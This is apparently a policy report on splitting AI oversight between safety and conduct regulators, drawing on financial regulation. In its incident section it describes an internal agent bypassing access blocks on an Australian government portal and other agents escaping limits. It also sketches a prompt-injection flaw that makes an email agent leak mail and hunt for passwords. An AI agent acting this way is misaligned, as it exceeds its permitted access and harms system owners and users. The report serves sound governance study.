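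The Financial Services and Markets Act, as Parliament amended it in 2012, gives the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority a statutory duty to coordinate. Each must consult the other before doing anything that could seriously harm the other's objectives. Each must also, where appropriate, obtain information and advice that the other is likely to have. The duty applies only as far as it is compatible with each regulator's own objectives and its burden is not out of proportion to its benefits.

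The British wording makes the regulator that lacks information mainly responsible for seeking it. That works when the PRA knows what to ask for, but DNB could hardly have asked for a file it did not know existed. Hayne's duty to notify is stronger here because it falls on the regulator that holds the warning, but it works only if that regulator recognises that the facts might involve a breach of rules the other regulator enforces.

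**A memorandum of understanding** turns the duty into working arrangements, such as who calls whom and how quickly. The PRA and the FCA must have one, review it every year and give it to the Treasury, which lays it before Parliament. APRA and ASIC signed their first in 1998, so they had one when HIH failed. They signed a new one in November 2019, and Hayne wanted them to review it every two years and report annually on how it was working. A memorandum is usually not enforceable in court, so it depends on someone outside checking whether the regulators follow it.

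**Cross-membership of boards** lets the leaders of each regulator see the other's priorities. The head of the FCA sits on the committee that runs the PRA, and the head of the PRA sits on the FCA's board. British law bars each of them from the other body's discussions about particular firms, so this arrangement can reveal conflicting plans for a whole industry but would not pass on a warning about one bank.

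**Joint teams** work at the level where most warnings arise. The PRA and the FCA hold joint meetings, called supervisory colleges, where their supervisors compare findings on firms that both oversee. The euro area has gone further since 2014, giving each large bank a joint supervisory team with staff from the European Central Bank and the national authorities. The members of those teams all do the same prudential job, so the teams are only partial evidence that safety and conduct staff would work well together.

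In Australia, APRA and ASIC jointly administer a single law, the Financial Accountability Regime, which makes senior executives answerable for specific parts of their business. It has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025.

There is little evidence on whether this coordination works. The PRA and the FCA review their memorandum each year and usually report that coordination is going well, but they are assessing themselves. When the Treasury asked firms for their views in 2019, they complained mainly about the volume and timing of demands from many regulators at once. The Treasury responded by having the regulators publish a shared timetable of planned changes. The timetable helps firms plan their work, but it does little to show whether a warning would pass from one regulator to another, which firms are badly placed to judge.

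Australia created a Financial Regulator Assessment Authority in 2021, on Hayne's advice, to examine APRA and ASIC from outside. Its first two reviews focused on how each regulator did its own job. Neither country seems to have taken a sample of old warnings from one regulator's files and checked how many the other received, and when, though that would be the most direct test.

### The Medicare portal incident

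When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, several agencies each needed part of the information about the incident. The government had no AI safety regulator at the time, so the incident cannot show how a split would have performed, but it is unusually well documented. On 23 November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the events.

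The agent was an experimental model for use inside OpenAI, without the full safeguards of the company's public products. Its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it bypassed access blocks at the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public files. It also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

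| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Who learned of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | Nobody yet in government |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check | Services Australia's cybersecurity team |
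| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and reports it | Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
| About 19 September | Word reaches the centre of government | Prime minister's office, National Cyber Security Coordinator, AI Safety Institute |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | |

The prime minister dates the break-in to 18 June, which was the date in California when it happened. OpenAI sent its email 84 days later, and the AI Safety Institute heard about the break-in nine days after that. The company was therefore responsible for about nine-tenths of the delay. It took up to 55 days to notice what its agent had done, then waited at least 29 more before telling the government. OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating first, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post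 that compiles press reports. The company accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

No information-sharing gateway or memorandum between regulators could have shortened those 84 days, because no authority had anything to share. A reporting deadline could have removed most of the last 29 days. A company cannot report what it has not found, so only a duty to monitor its agents would have helped with the first 55 days.

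Continuing supervision might also have prompted an earlier search. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about that break-in on 24 July, so one Australian agency already knew that OpenAI's agents could get out of control. A safety regulator with the power to question developers could have asked OpenAI that week whether any of its agents had accessed Australian systems, and demanded partial answers as OpenAI found them.

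The last nine days of the delay occurred within government. OpenAI reported the matter to Services Australia as a "security vulnerability", in an email to an inbox meant for such reports. The cybersecurity team confirmed the flaw, fixed it and told the national cyber agency. These steps were sensible, but they dealt only with the server. Somebody also needed to ask what was wrong with the model, and the AI Safety Institute, which was best qualified to do so, was among the last to hear.

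So the warning stalled inside one government, between agencies whose mandates didn't compete. That weakens the claim that merging regulators would prevent such losses. It also shows how much depends on the label the first person gives an incident.

### Whom would a split system have told first?

Under the kind of split Australia now seems to be moving towards, OpenAI would have had to notify the planned safety regulator, because a model had escaped its limits during internal use. The conduct regulators would have had little basis to act, since no customer was involved and the agent apparently took no personal data.

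If the agent had copied patients' records, Services Australia would have had to tell the privacy commissioner, because Australian privacy law requires organisations that hold personal data to report serious breaches. The commissioner, which regulates conduct, might then have learned of the incident from Services Australia before the safety regulator heard from the developer. A duty to notify like Hayne's would matter a great deal in that case, provided the commissioner's staff recognised that a rogue agent was more than an ordinary data breach.

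Reporting rules can also fail whichever regulator is in charge. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that Californian officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers share the lessons with one another. GovAI recommends that governments extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The Medicare agent would fall into the last category, even though it did little lasting damage.

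Elsewhere the choice still lies largely with companies. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that developers decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. For example, Anthropic itself told the US government that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was meant to use failed to load. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a White House task force then declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. If reports go to a defence department, a consumer protection agency such as the FTC will probably see them only if the process is designed to share them.

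Australia's review may have established what happened during the nine days, but the government has not published the findings. The *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) asked the review to consider reporting thresholds, information sharing and how officials should escalate an incident. Services Australia and the Signals Directorate helped carry out the review, although it also covered their own handling of the email. Only the 18 recommendations are public. The third is for the government to consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, and it sets no date.

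### Secrets that banks do not have

Financial supervisors also keep secrets, because news that a regulator is worried about a bank can start a run on it. But most financial secrets stop being sensitive within months, and supervisors can safely share them with each other. Some findings about AI models are dangerous because whoever reads them next might misuse them, and they can stay dangerous for years.

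Testing whether a model helps someone build a nuclear weapon requires examiners who know how to build one, and much of that knowledge is classified. The results may therefore be classified too. A consumer regulator with no security-cleared staff could not legally read them, even if the law gave the two regulators broad permission to share information.

A safety regulator could partly get round this by giving a conduct regulator a usable conclusion, such as "this product must not go on sale to the public until the developer fixes it", and keeping the evidence to itself. The US National Nuclear Security Administration did something similar in 2025, when it wanted to help Anthropic detect dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons without giving the company classified material. It drew up a list of warning signs that it could lawfully share, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter.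 The conduct regulator would have to take the safety regulator's conclusion on trust, which is a problem if it later has to defend its action in court.

An incident file may reveal trade secrets about how a company trains its models. Developers will worry more about sharing these with a conduct regulator than with a safety regulator, because conduct regulators often work through public lawsuits. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. A two-regulator law could go further and forbid the regulator that receives a report to publish technical details or pass them to a third body.

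A stricter rule would stop the conduct regulator from using shared information as evidence, so it would have to collect its own. Australia has similar "limited use" rules for cyberattacks. The Signals Directorate can take information from a hacked company to help deal with the attack, but regulators generally cannot use it against the company. The fourth recommendation of the Medicare review asks the government to explore similar protection for AI developers who report incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). GovAI also wants governments to try safe harbours for early, candid reports.

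These protections conflict with Hayne's duty to notify. If a safety regulator promises a developer that its report won't lead to punishment, it cannot freely hand the report to a regulator whose job includes punishing. If it makes no such promise, it may receive fewer reports. One compromise is to protect the report but not the underlying facts. The safety regulator could tell the conduct regulator when an incident happened and which customers it affected, and the conduct regulator could then use its own powers to find out the rest. That would be slower, and the developer would have to answer some questions twice.

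Each extra copy of a dangerous finding gives thieves and careless officials another chance to expose it. Suppose each body that holds a file has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The risk of a leak is then 2% with one body, about 4% with two, and about 23% if all 13 of Ireland's market surveillance authorities have a copy. The 2% figure is invented, but the example shows that going from one regulator to two adds less risk than routinely copying everything to everyone who might be interested.

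Under the EU's AI Act, when police or immigration authorities develop their own high-risk AI systems, the technical documents stay on their premises. Officials from the supervising authority may see them on request, but only if they have the right security clearance. A conduct regulator could likewise send cleared officials to read a file at the safety regulator's office.

In most cases it would not need to, because the sensitive parts of an incident file seldom concern customers. A file on something like the Medicare incident might divide as follows.

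| Part of the file | Safety regulator | Conduct regulator | Cyber agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date, systems affected, any personal data taken | Full copy | Full copy | Full copy |
| How the agent got in | Full copy | A one-line description | Full copy |
| Records of the agent's reasoning and actions | Full copy | Relevant parts, read on site | On request |
| How the developer trained the model | Full copy | Nothing | Nothing |
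| Whether the company sells a product based on the same model | Full copy | Full copy | Full copy |

The last row is easy to forget because OpenAI's agent was an internal prototype. But if a company sells a closely related model to the public, its customers may be giving that model access to their email and bank accounts.

### One place to report

A developer in the middle of an incident should not have to work out which regulator to notify. Governments can avoid this by giving the two regulators a single reporting point that receives and distributes every report. Australian finance already works partly this way. Firms under the Financial Accountability Regime file through APRA's online system, and ASIC gets access to the information. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a similar single entry point for cyber incidents and data breaches, which would pass each company's report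 to every authority that needed it.

For frontier AI, it could work like this:

1. The developer files a short first report within a fixed time of becoming aware of an incident, say 24 hours, even if it has not finished investigating. The form asks for facts, such as what the model did and whose systems it touched, and does not ask the developer to classify the incident.
2. A duty officer, available day and night, acknowledges the report and alerts the owner of any affected system.
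3. Within another day, both regulators receive the basic facts. The more sensitive parts go only to those who need them.
4. Each regulator replies in writing that it is taking the case, taking part of it or leaving it to the other. If both decline, the safety regulator has to keep it until they agree otherwise.
5. The developer sends further findings to the same place, and both regulators can see when the case closes and why.

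The law should also say that a report to this point counts as a report to both regulators. Otherwise a cautious company will send each regulator a separate report, and the two may differ.

The third step deals with the undelivered warning. Under these deadlines, the AI Safety Institute's counterpart in a split system would have heard about the Medicare portal within two days of OpenAI learning of it, or by about 14 August. In fact the institute heard more than a month later. The fourth step deals with the matter that neither regulator takes responsibility for, since neither could any longer take silence to mean that the other was acting.

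A single reporting point works equally well for an integrated regulator, whose safety and conduct divisions would otherwise have to find each other's files. It therefore removes some of a merger's advantage over a split, at a modest cost. It also concentrates the risk of failure. The Services Australia inbox, which staff checked once a day, was also a single point of contact.

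## Who decides when safety and conduct orders conflict?

A safety regulator and a conduct regulator may want a developer to do incompatible things, even after reading the same incident file. The safety regulator might want the developer to keep conversations for a year so that investigators can trace an attacker, while the conduct regulator wants them deleted after a month.

In an integrated regulator, the chief settles such a dispute internally. The developer gets one instruction, perhaps within hours, but outsiders may never learn that anyone disagreed or which goal the chief preferred. A permanent integrated regulator could partly remedy this by putting safety and conduct staff in separate units and keeping a written record whenever the units disagreed, although one person would still decide. In April 2012, during its last year, the FSA reorganised its staff into prudential and conduct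 units that pursued their own priorities, according to the UK government's later review of the reforms.

Separate regulators have to tell each other, and sometimes the public, what they want, so a trade-off is harder to hide. But the law then needs a rule for settling their disagreements. During the run on Northern Rock, nobody had clear authority to put a secret rescue loan ahead of disclosure to investors.

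### The British veto

Britain's rule favours the prudential regulator. A section of the Financial Services and Markets Act headed *Power of PRA to require FCA to refrain from specified action* lets the PRA stop the FCA on three conditions:

1. The FCA is proposing to use its regulatory or insolvency powers, broadly speaking, on firms that the PRA also supervises.
2. The PRA thinks this may threaten the stability of the UK financial system, make one of those firms fail in a way that would harm the system, or threaten the continuity of core services.
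3. The PRA thinks a direction is necessary to avoid that result.

The PRA can then tell the FCA not to use the power, or not to use it in a particular way, for a fixed period or until further notice. The FCA may refuse only if obeying would breach Britain's international obligations. For example, if the FCA wanted a large bank to pay £5 billion in compensation at once, the PRA could block the order or insist on instalments.

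Under the Financial Services and Markets Act, the PRA must consult the FCA before giving a direction. It must also give written reasons, publish them, and send copies to the Treasury, which lays them before Parliament. The PRA can keep a direction secret if it decides, after consulting the Treasury, that publication would be against the public interest, but it must review that decision from time to time.

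The act makes it easier for the PRA to issue a direction about with-profits insurance, in which the insurer has discretion over how much policyholders receive. The PRA need only think that the direction is "desirable" to advance its objectives, and it does not have to send the direction to the Treasury. Paying current policyholders more can leave an insurer with less money for future ones, so fairness and solvency are hard to separate. Parliament evidently thought that the prudential regulator should win more easily in some disputes than in others.

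The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) does not seem to have published any direction to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) under the main power. The section of its 2025/26 annual report on working with the FCA covers bankers' pay, incident reporting and enforcement, but does not mention a veto. The act's schedule on the FCA requires the FCA to list any directions in its own annual report. That duty also has a public-interest exception, so a secret direction is possible but unlikely.

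### The American council

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes rules on how banks and lenders treat customers, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council can set those rules aside. The Treasury Secretary chairs the Council. Its other voting members are an independent insurance expert and the heads of eight federal regulators, including the bureau.

The statute, in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, makes it difficult for the Council to set aside a bureau rule. An agency on the Council must first try in good faith to settle its concerns with the bureau, and must file a petition within 10 days of the rule's publication. Members may vote to set the rule aside only if their own agencies have formally determined that it would endanger the banking system or financial stability. Two-thirds of the serving members must agree, which means seven votes when all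 ten seats are filled.

The Council normally has 45 days to decide, or up to 90 if it suspends the rule in the meantime. One clause lets the chair order a suspension, but another appears to require a two-thirds vote. The petition fails if the Council does nothing. If the Council sets the rule aside, it must publish its reasons, which a court can review.

The Council's power is much narrower than the PRA's. The Council can act only against a finished rule, so it could not stop the bureau from suing a particular bank. Its members must also find that the rule *would* cause danger, whereas the PRA need only think that the FCA's action *may* cause it.

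The Council came closest to using the power in July 2017, over a bureau rule that barred financial firms from using arbitration clauses to keep customers out of class actions. Keith Noreika, the acting head of the agency that supervises national banks, wrote to the bureau about "safety and soundness". Insurance Journal's *Consumer Protection Bureau Vows to Defend Mandatory Arbitration Ban* (2017) described his letter as clearing the way for a petition under an untested provision. CU Times (2017) reported that Noreika then let the 10-day deadline for a petition pass. Congress repealed the rule that autumn, so the rule's opponents did not need the Council's seven votes.

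The Council had still not voted on, suspended or set aside any of the bureau's rules by November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). The Council also has a formal process for disputes over which agency should regulate something, but it produces only a non-binding recommendation, and no agency has ever used it.

### Do these vetoes put stability above consumers?

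The FCA has no matching power to stop the PRA, and the consumer bureau cannot ask the Council to set aside a banking rule that hurts customers. An obvious objection is that the law treats protecting customers as the less important job.

The usual defence of the British veto is that customers also suffer when a banking system collapses. That is reasonable for real emergencies, but the veto applies only when a firm's failure would damage the wider system, so it mainly protects large firms. A small lender's customers might get their compensation even if paying it ruined the lender, while a giant bank's customers might have to wait. Under a similar veto, an AI developer that hospitals and power companies depended on could be shielded from a conduct regulator's orders.

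The FCA, a conduct regulator, can also veto action by the Payment Systems Regulator that may make it harder for the FCA to meet its general duties, under a provision in Better Regulation's *Power of FCA to require Regulator to refrain from specified action*. Lawmakers could give an AI conduct regulator a similar power over a safety regulator, but if both had unrestricted vetoes, neither might be able to act.

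The lack of public use is hard to interpret. Serious conflicts may be rare. The weaker regulator may also give way in private because it knows it would lose, in which case the public sees almost as little of the trade-offs under twin peaks as it would under an integrated regulator.

### Conflicts that AI developers already face

**Keeping and deleting conversations.** In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the conversations as evidence. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, and European law gives people the right to have their data erased, with some exceptions. In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI answered the question of whether the order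 broke European privacy law by saying that it was complying because it had to follow the law.

A higher judge, Sidney Stein, kept the order in force on 26 June (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms*). In October, Wang issued an order ending OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations as of 26 September (Engadget, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*). The hold no longer covered conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, but OpenAI was still storing some other conversations dating from April to September.

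Stein later upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with users' identifying details removed. He found that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against the value of the evidence (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In 2026 the publishers accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and asked for sanctions (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*), although the company had also faced complaints for keeping too much data.

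No safety regulator took part in this case, but one investigating misuse could want the same records. It could reduce the conflict by requiring developers to keep only the conversations their filters flagged, but this rule would miss an attacker whose messages each looked harmless.

Safety and conduct orders could conflict over monitoring and confidentiality. OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers could read the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others, and that it might refer imminent threats to the police. A safety regulator would probably want at least that much monitoring. But in 2026 two users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI had misled customers about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies were reviewing millions of chats without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

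Clear notice to users would address the alleged deception, but it would not settle how much a company should read, because people who know a stranger may see their conversations might not ask a chatbot about an illness or an abusive partner.

An order to announce a flaw can conflict with an order to keep it quiet. European data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authorities. If the breach creates a high risk for the people affected, the company must also tell them without undue delay. But security researchers commonly keep a software flaw secret until the maker has had time to fix it, because an announcement helps attackers as well as users.

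**Cooperating and competing.** Developers may want to warn each other about a dangerous technique or agree to delay a release until they have all fixed the same weakness. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals that reduce what customers can buy, and it has to because companies can use technical cooperation as cover for such agreements. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because, in talks about cleaning diesel exhaust, they had agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. They were free to cooperate on the technology itself.

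A safety regulator could avoid much of this conflict by ordering the delay itself, because a developer that obeys a binding order has a better defence than one that joins a private pact. The competition authority should still see the order beforehand, in case the developers proposed it to keep out a smaller rival.

### One flaw under three systems

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that reads and answers its customers' email. A researcher discovers that a hidden instruction on a web page can make the agent send its user's messages to a stranger. The same trick can make the agent search other companies' systems for passwords. A few thieves are already using it to steal the contents of 50 mailboxes an hour. The fix will take 72 hours.

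The conduct regulator wants the developer to warn users at hour 24 so that they can disconnect their mailboxes. The safety regulator wants the developer to say nothing until the fix is ready, because it expects a warning to attract imitators. Suppose imitators would raise the theft to 400 mailboxes an hour if every user ignored the warning. If a share *d* of users disconnected, the thieves would take 400 × (1 − *d*) an hour. Without a warning they would take 50 an hour, so a warning would reduce the theft only if *d* were above 87.5%.

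| Users who disconnect | Mailboxes lost in the first 24 hours | Lost in the next 48 hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1,200 | 2,400 | 3,600 |
| 95% after a warning | 1,200 | 960 | 2,160 |
| 50% after a warning | 1,200 | 9,600 | 10,800 |

Conduct staff probably know more about how people respond to warnings, and safety staff more about how fast attackers copy each other, so either group could make a bad decision by itself. The figures leave out the harm to companies whose passwords the agent might find. Counting that harm would strengthen the case for silence.

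As a third option, the developer could switch off the agent's access to email, which would stop the theft but leave thousands of small businesses with unanswered messages. Here is one plausible course of events under each system, starting when the developer receives the researcher's report. In all three systems, the developer has confirmed the flaw and told the authorities by hour 4.

| Hour | Integrated regulator | Two equal regulators | Two regulators with a safety veto |
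|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Both divisions brief the chief | One regulator orders a warning by hour 24; the other orders silence until hour 72 | The conduct regulator consults the safety regulator about a warning |
| 10 | The chief orders the developer to switch off email access and say nothing about the flaw | The developer replies that it cannot obey both | The safety regulator forbids the warning, in writing |
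| 24 | Users see a maintenance notice | The developer asks a court for an urgent ruling | Users know nothing, and the theft continues |
| 36 | No change | The regulators compromise: email access goes off, and users get a warning without technical details | No change |
| 72 | The developer installs the fix and tells users | The developer installs the fix and gives users the details | The developer installs the fix and tells users |
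| Mailboxes lost | 500 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Later | The conduct division's objection stays in an internal file | Court papers show both positions | The safety regulator publishes its reasons |

The integrated regulator is fastest here because its chief can look for an answer that satisfies both divisions. But the chief could just as easily have chosen silence and left email access on. The developer would then have lost 3,600 mailboxes, and the public might never have learned that the regulator's own staff had argued for a warning. Users also spend almost three days believing a misleading maintenance notice, which is awkward for a regulator responsible for honest treatment of customers to approve.

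The equal regulators lose a day and a half arguing, and the court papers may alert attackers before the compromise takes effect. But users get an honest warning halfway through, and a parliamentary committee could later question both regulators. If the regulators had refused to compromise and the judge had needed a week, the developer would have had to choose which order to break.

With a veto, the legal position is clear by hour 10 and everyone knows who made the decision. But a regulator that can veto the other's order has less reason to bargain. The regulator with the veto could have ordered the switch-off itself, but it worried mainly about imitators, and the veto dealt with them. Publishing the reasons later helps Parliament judge the decision, but it doesn't help people who have already lost their mail.

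### Who should break the tie?

A **veto** suits emergencies in which delay could cause severe, irreversible harm. If the safety regulator only had to believe that a conduct order might increase some risk, it could block almost any order, since nearly every change to a model has uncertain effects. The British requirement that a direction be necessary is a useful limit. An AI law could also require the safety regulator to consider whether a less drastic measure, such as switching off one feature, would be enough.

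A **time-limited hold** is a veto that expires. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a similar rule in 2023. Listed companies must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material to investors, but the attorney general can delay disclosure for up to 30 days if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Longer delays require further decisions. This is better than the PRA's power to block an action "until revoked", because officials have to justify each extension. But a hold only postpones a conflict over a permanent rule, such as how long developers should keep conversations.

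A **joint panel** could settle those lasting questions if it had a way to avoid deadlock. An amendment in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services Bill Debate* (2021) would have created a coordination committee for the PRA and the FCA, chaired by the governor of the Bank of England. That would have given the Bank an advantage, since the PRA is part of it. The amendment did not become law. The government has pointed instead to the regulators' memorandum and to a forum that their chief executives chair jointly (Parallel Parliament). That forum deals mainly with the combined burden of new rules on firms. An AI panel would need an independent chair with a casting vote, and probably someone to speak for users.

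A minister can act quickly and is accountable to parliament. After the financial crisis, the UK government gave the Chancellor power to take charge when public money was at risk. An AI minister is less suited to settling these conflicts if the same department promotes the industry or buys its products. It would be safer for ministers to set priorities in advance. The British Treasury can already decide by order which financial regulator has primary responsibility for a particular matter, but both Houses of Parliament must approve the order. In urgent cases, the order takes effect before approval but lapses after 28 days, not counting recesses, unless both Houses approve it.

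A **court** is independent and gives public reasons, but it can be slow. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations lasted more than four months. Stein reviewed the order to hand over conversations only for clear or legal error, rather than deciding the matter afresh. Judges depend on the parties to present each side, and the people whose chats were at stake were not parties. Courts are therefore more useful for reviewing a regulator's decision than for making an urgent first decision.

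The best arrangement for two AI regulators is probably a panel for lasting rules and a short safety hold for emergencies. The safety regulator could block a conduct order for 72 hours and renew the hold once with written reasons. After that, it would have to persuade a judge. The conduct regulator could still order anything the hold did not cover, including the switch-off in the example. Both regulators would publish their positions once the danger had passed.

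The law would also have to protect a developer from being fined for not reporting a breach while the safety regulator's hold on disclosure was in force. A national law can prevent fines only from that country's own authorities. If the agent had customers in Europe, an Australian safety regulator could not suspend the 72-hour deadline for reporting the breach there, so Australian and European authorities would need an agreement before the first such case.

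## Would a split help AI developers shop for or capture a regulator?

A company can shop for a regulator only if several regulators do the same job and the company can choose among them. American banks have had such a choice since 1863. Twin peaks doesn't offer one, because both regulators supervise every covered firm.

An AI developer that answered to both a safety regulator and a conduct regulator would be in the same position, so the American evidence is mostly about a different arrangement. It is still useful because a badly drawn boundary between two AI regulators could accidentally give developers a similar choice.

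### Banks that changed supervisors

An American bank chooses its supervisor when it chooses its charter, the licence it operates under. A nationally chartered bank answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

The agencies apply broadly similar rules, but the OCC and most state departments charge fees to the banks they oversee, so they lose money when a bank leaves. When Chase Manhattan took a state charter after a merger in 1995, the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget. When Chase's successor, J. P. Morgan Chase Bank, went back to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue. Rosen (2005) gives both figures in *Switching primary federal regulators* and counts 2,298 changes of federal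 regulator between 1977 and 2003. About one bank in ten changed at least once.

Rosen looked for a "race for the bottom", in which agencies attract banks by tolerating risk, and did not find one. Based on their accounts when they switched agencies, about 1.8% of the banks should have failed within five years. About 1.5% did, a difference that could be chance. Banks that switched after 1991 also became more profitable. Rosen's explanation is that agencies specialise, so a bank with a new strategy can find examiners who understand it. In an earlier study, *Is Three a Crowd?* (2003), Rosen adds that some banks switched to get away from examiners who wanted a quiet life and discouraged anything complicated.

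Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, is much less reassuring. Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Among nationally chartered banks rated 3, about two-thirds of those that switched charters got a better rating at the next examination, compared with about a third of those that didn't switch. The banks that switched may have been healthier to begin with, because supervisors are supposed to turn away weak applicants. Rezende therefore used differences in fees, which give some banks a reason to switch unrelated to their health. Switching still raised a bank's chance of a good rating to almost 100%, and banks that had switched failed more often than others with the same rating.

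These findings are compatible. If a new supervisor gives a shaky bank a better rating than it deserves, the bank will fail more often than others with that rating, even if the move itself did not make it any riskier. The rating then becomes a less reliable guide for regulators, who use it to decide how often to examine a bank and when to intervene. Rosen's data on failures also stopped in 2004, before the financial crisis tested the banks that had switched.

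### Two examiners, one bank

Comparisons like these are difficult because banks choose their supervisors, and cautious banks may choose differently from reckless ones. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by comparing the ratings that state and federal examiners give the same bank. Under a 1994 law, these examiners take turns at most healthy state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rating scale, and the bank can't choose whose turn it is. If a bank's ratings keep rising and falling as the examiners alternate, the examiners are probably responsible.

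Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners gave 62% of the downgrades at these banks and 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners gave just over half of the upgrades, which partly undid the federal downgrades. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. After a federal examination, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital, but their lending did not slow.

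Two of the four researchers were working at Federal Reserve Banks in March 2012, when the state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), sent them comments on the paper. Those two therefore had a tie to the Fed, which the paper found to be tougher than the states. But it found the same of the FDIC, and the rotation leaves little room for a biased choice of banks.

Leniency seems to have done harm. The harsher a bank's past federal ratings were compared with its state ratings, the likelier it was to get into serious trouble later. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, though this comparison cannot prove that leniency caused them.

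The best explanation Agarwal and colleagues found was concern for the local economy. Where unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal examiners was about 50% wider. State examiners were thus most lenient when banks were probably weakest. A national AI regulator could behave similarly towards a developer that employs thousands of local people, however many regulators the country has.

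The rotation also replaced a system in which both examiners inspected the banks every time. The researchers compared the affected banks with similar banks outside the scheme and found that alternating had made supervision more lenient. Governments could face the same problem if they agree to accept each other's model tests to save work. If a lenient country tests every second model, the stricter country loses control over half the tests.

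### Countrywide's move

Countrywide Financial, a large American mortgage lender, is the best-known case of a company that seems to have shopped for a regulator. In November 2006 it confirmed plans to give up its bank's national charter and move $88.9 billion of assets to a thrift charter, a licence for institutions that specialise in home loans, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006). The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) would then replace the OCC, which oversaw the bank, and the Federal Reserve, which oversaw its parent company. The OTS approved the charter in March 2007, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *OTS Approves Countrywide’s Thrift Charter Bid, Alignment of Regulatory, Business Objectives Complete* (2007).

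Countrywide said publicly that it wanted a single regulator focused on housing. Its internal papers, quoted in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *All In*, give other reasons. A briefing paper described the OTS as less "intrusive" than the Federal Reserve and generally considered "less sophisticated". "Pay option" mortgages let borrowers pay less than the interest due and add the rest to their debt. The chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, wrote that these loans troubled the Federal Reserve, but he thought they did not trouble the OTS. Meanwhile, the OTS had been promoting the benefits of its supervision in an "outreach effort".

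The OTS had a financial reason to welcome Countrywide. Fees from the thrifts it oversaw paid for its operations, according to a Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, argued in *Neglect and Inaction* that the OTS and the OCC had both come to treat banks as customers and avoided action that might drive them to another regulator.

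Countrywide's papers are strong evidence of what the company wanted, but weaker evidence of why the OTS was mild. The Regulatory Review's *The Final Days of the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2012) describes a study that compared thrifts with banks and with institutions that had changed charter. The study found little evidence that the OTS had used soft treatment to compete for fees. *Scoundrel or Scapegoat?* found that the OTS was not consistently the worst of the federal banking regulators. But *The death of a regulator* found that supervision of former OTS thrifts became stricter once other agencies took over, so the OTS probably was lenient, whatever its motives.

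The move also came too late to explain Countrywide's downfall. The company had made many of its worst loans under its old supervisors, and it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America in January 2008, ten months after the OTS approved its charter.

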